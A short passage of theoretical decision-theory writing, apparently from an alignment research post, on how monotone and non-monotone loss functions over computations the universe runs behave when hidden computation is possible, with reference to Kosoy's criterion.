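A monotone loss allows a guarantee that holds up better against hidden computation. Suppose instead that the program simulates someone happy, that the loss is 1 if the universe never runs it and 0 if it does, and that running it on the agent's own computer adds 0.3. The agent knows only what the screen shows, but running the program guarantees a loss of 0.3. A hidden chip may already be running the program, which would make the added 0.3 unnecessary, but the chip can't push the loss above 0.3. With the loss for pain, the conservative transform of the same description gives a loss of 0 for leaving the machine alone, and a hidden chip that runs the program raises the loss to 1.

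For a loss that isn't monotone, a guarantee that holds under each hypothesis therefore needs the prior to place some restriction on hidden computations. Kosoy's criterion for learning mathematics already works this way, since its prior about physics is fixed. An agent using this criterion could turn down the ice cream if its prior made torture inside the quarks unlikely, but it could never check whether the torture was happening.
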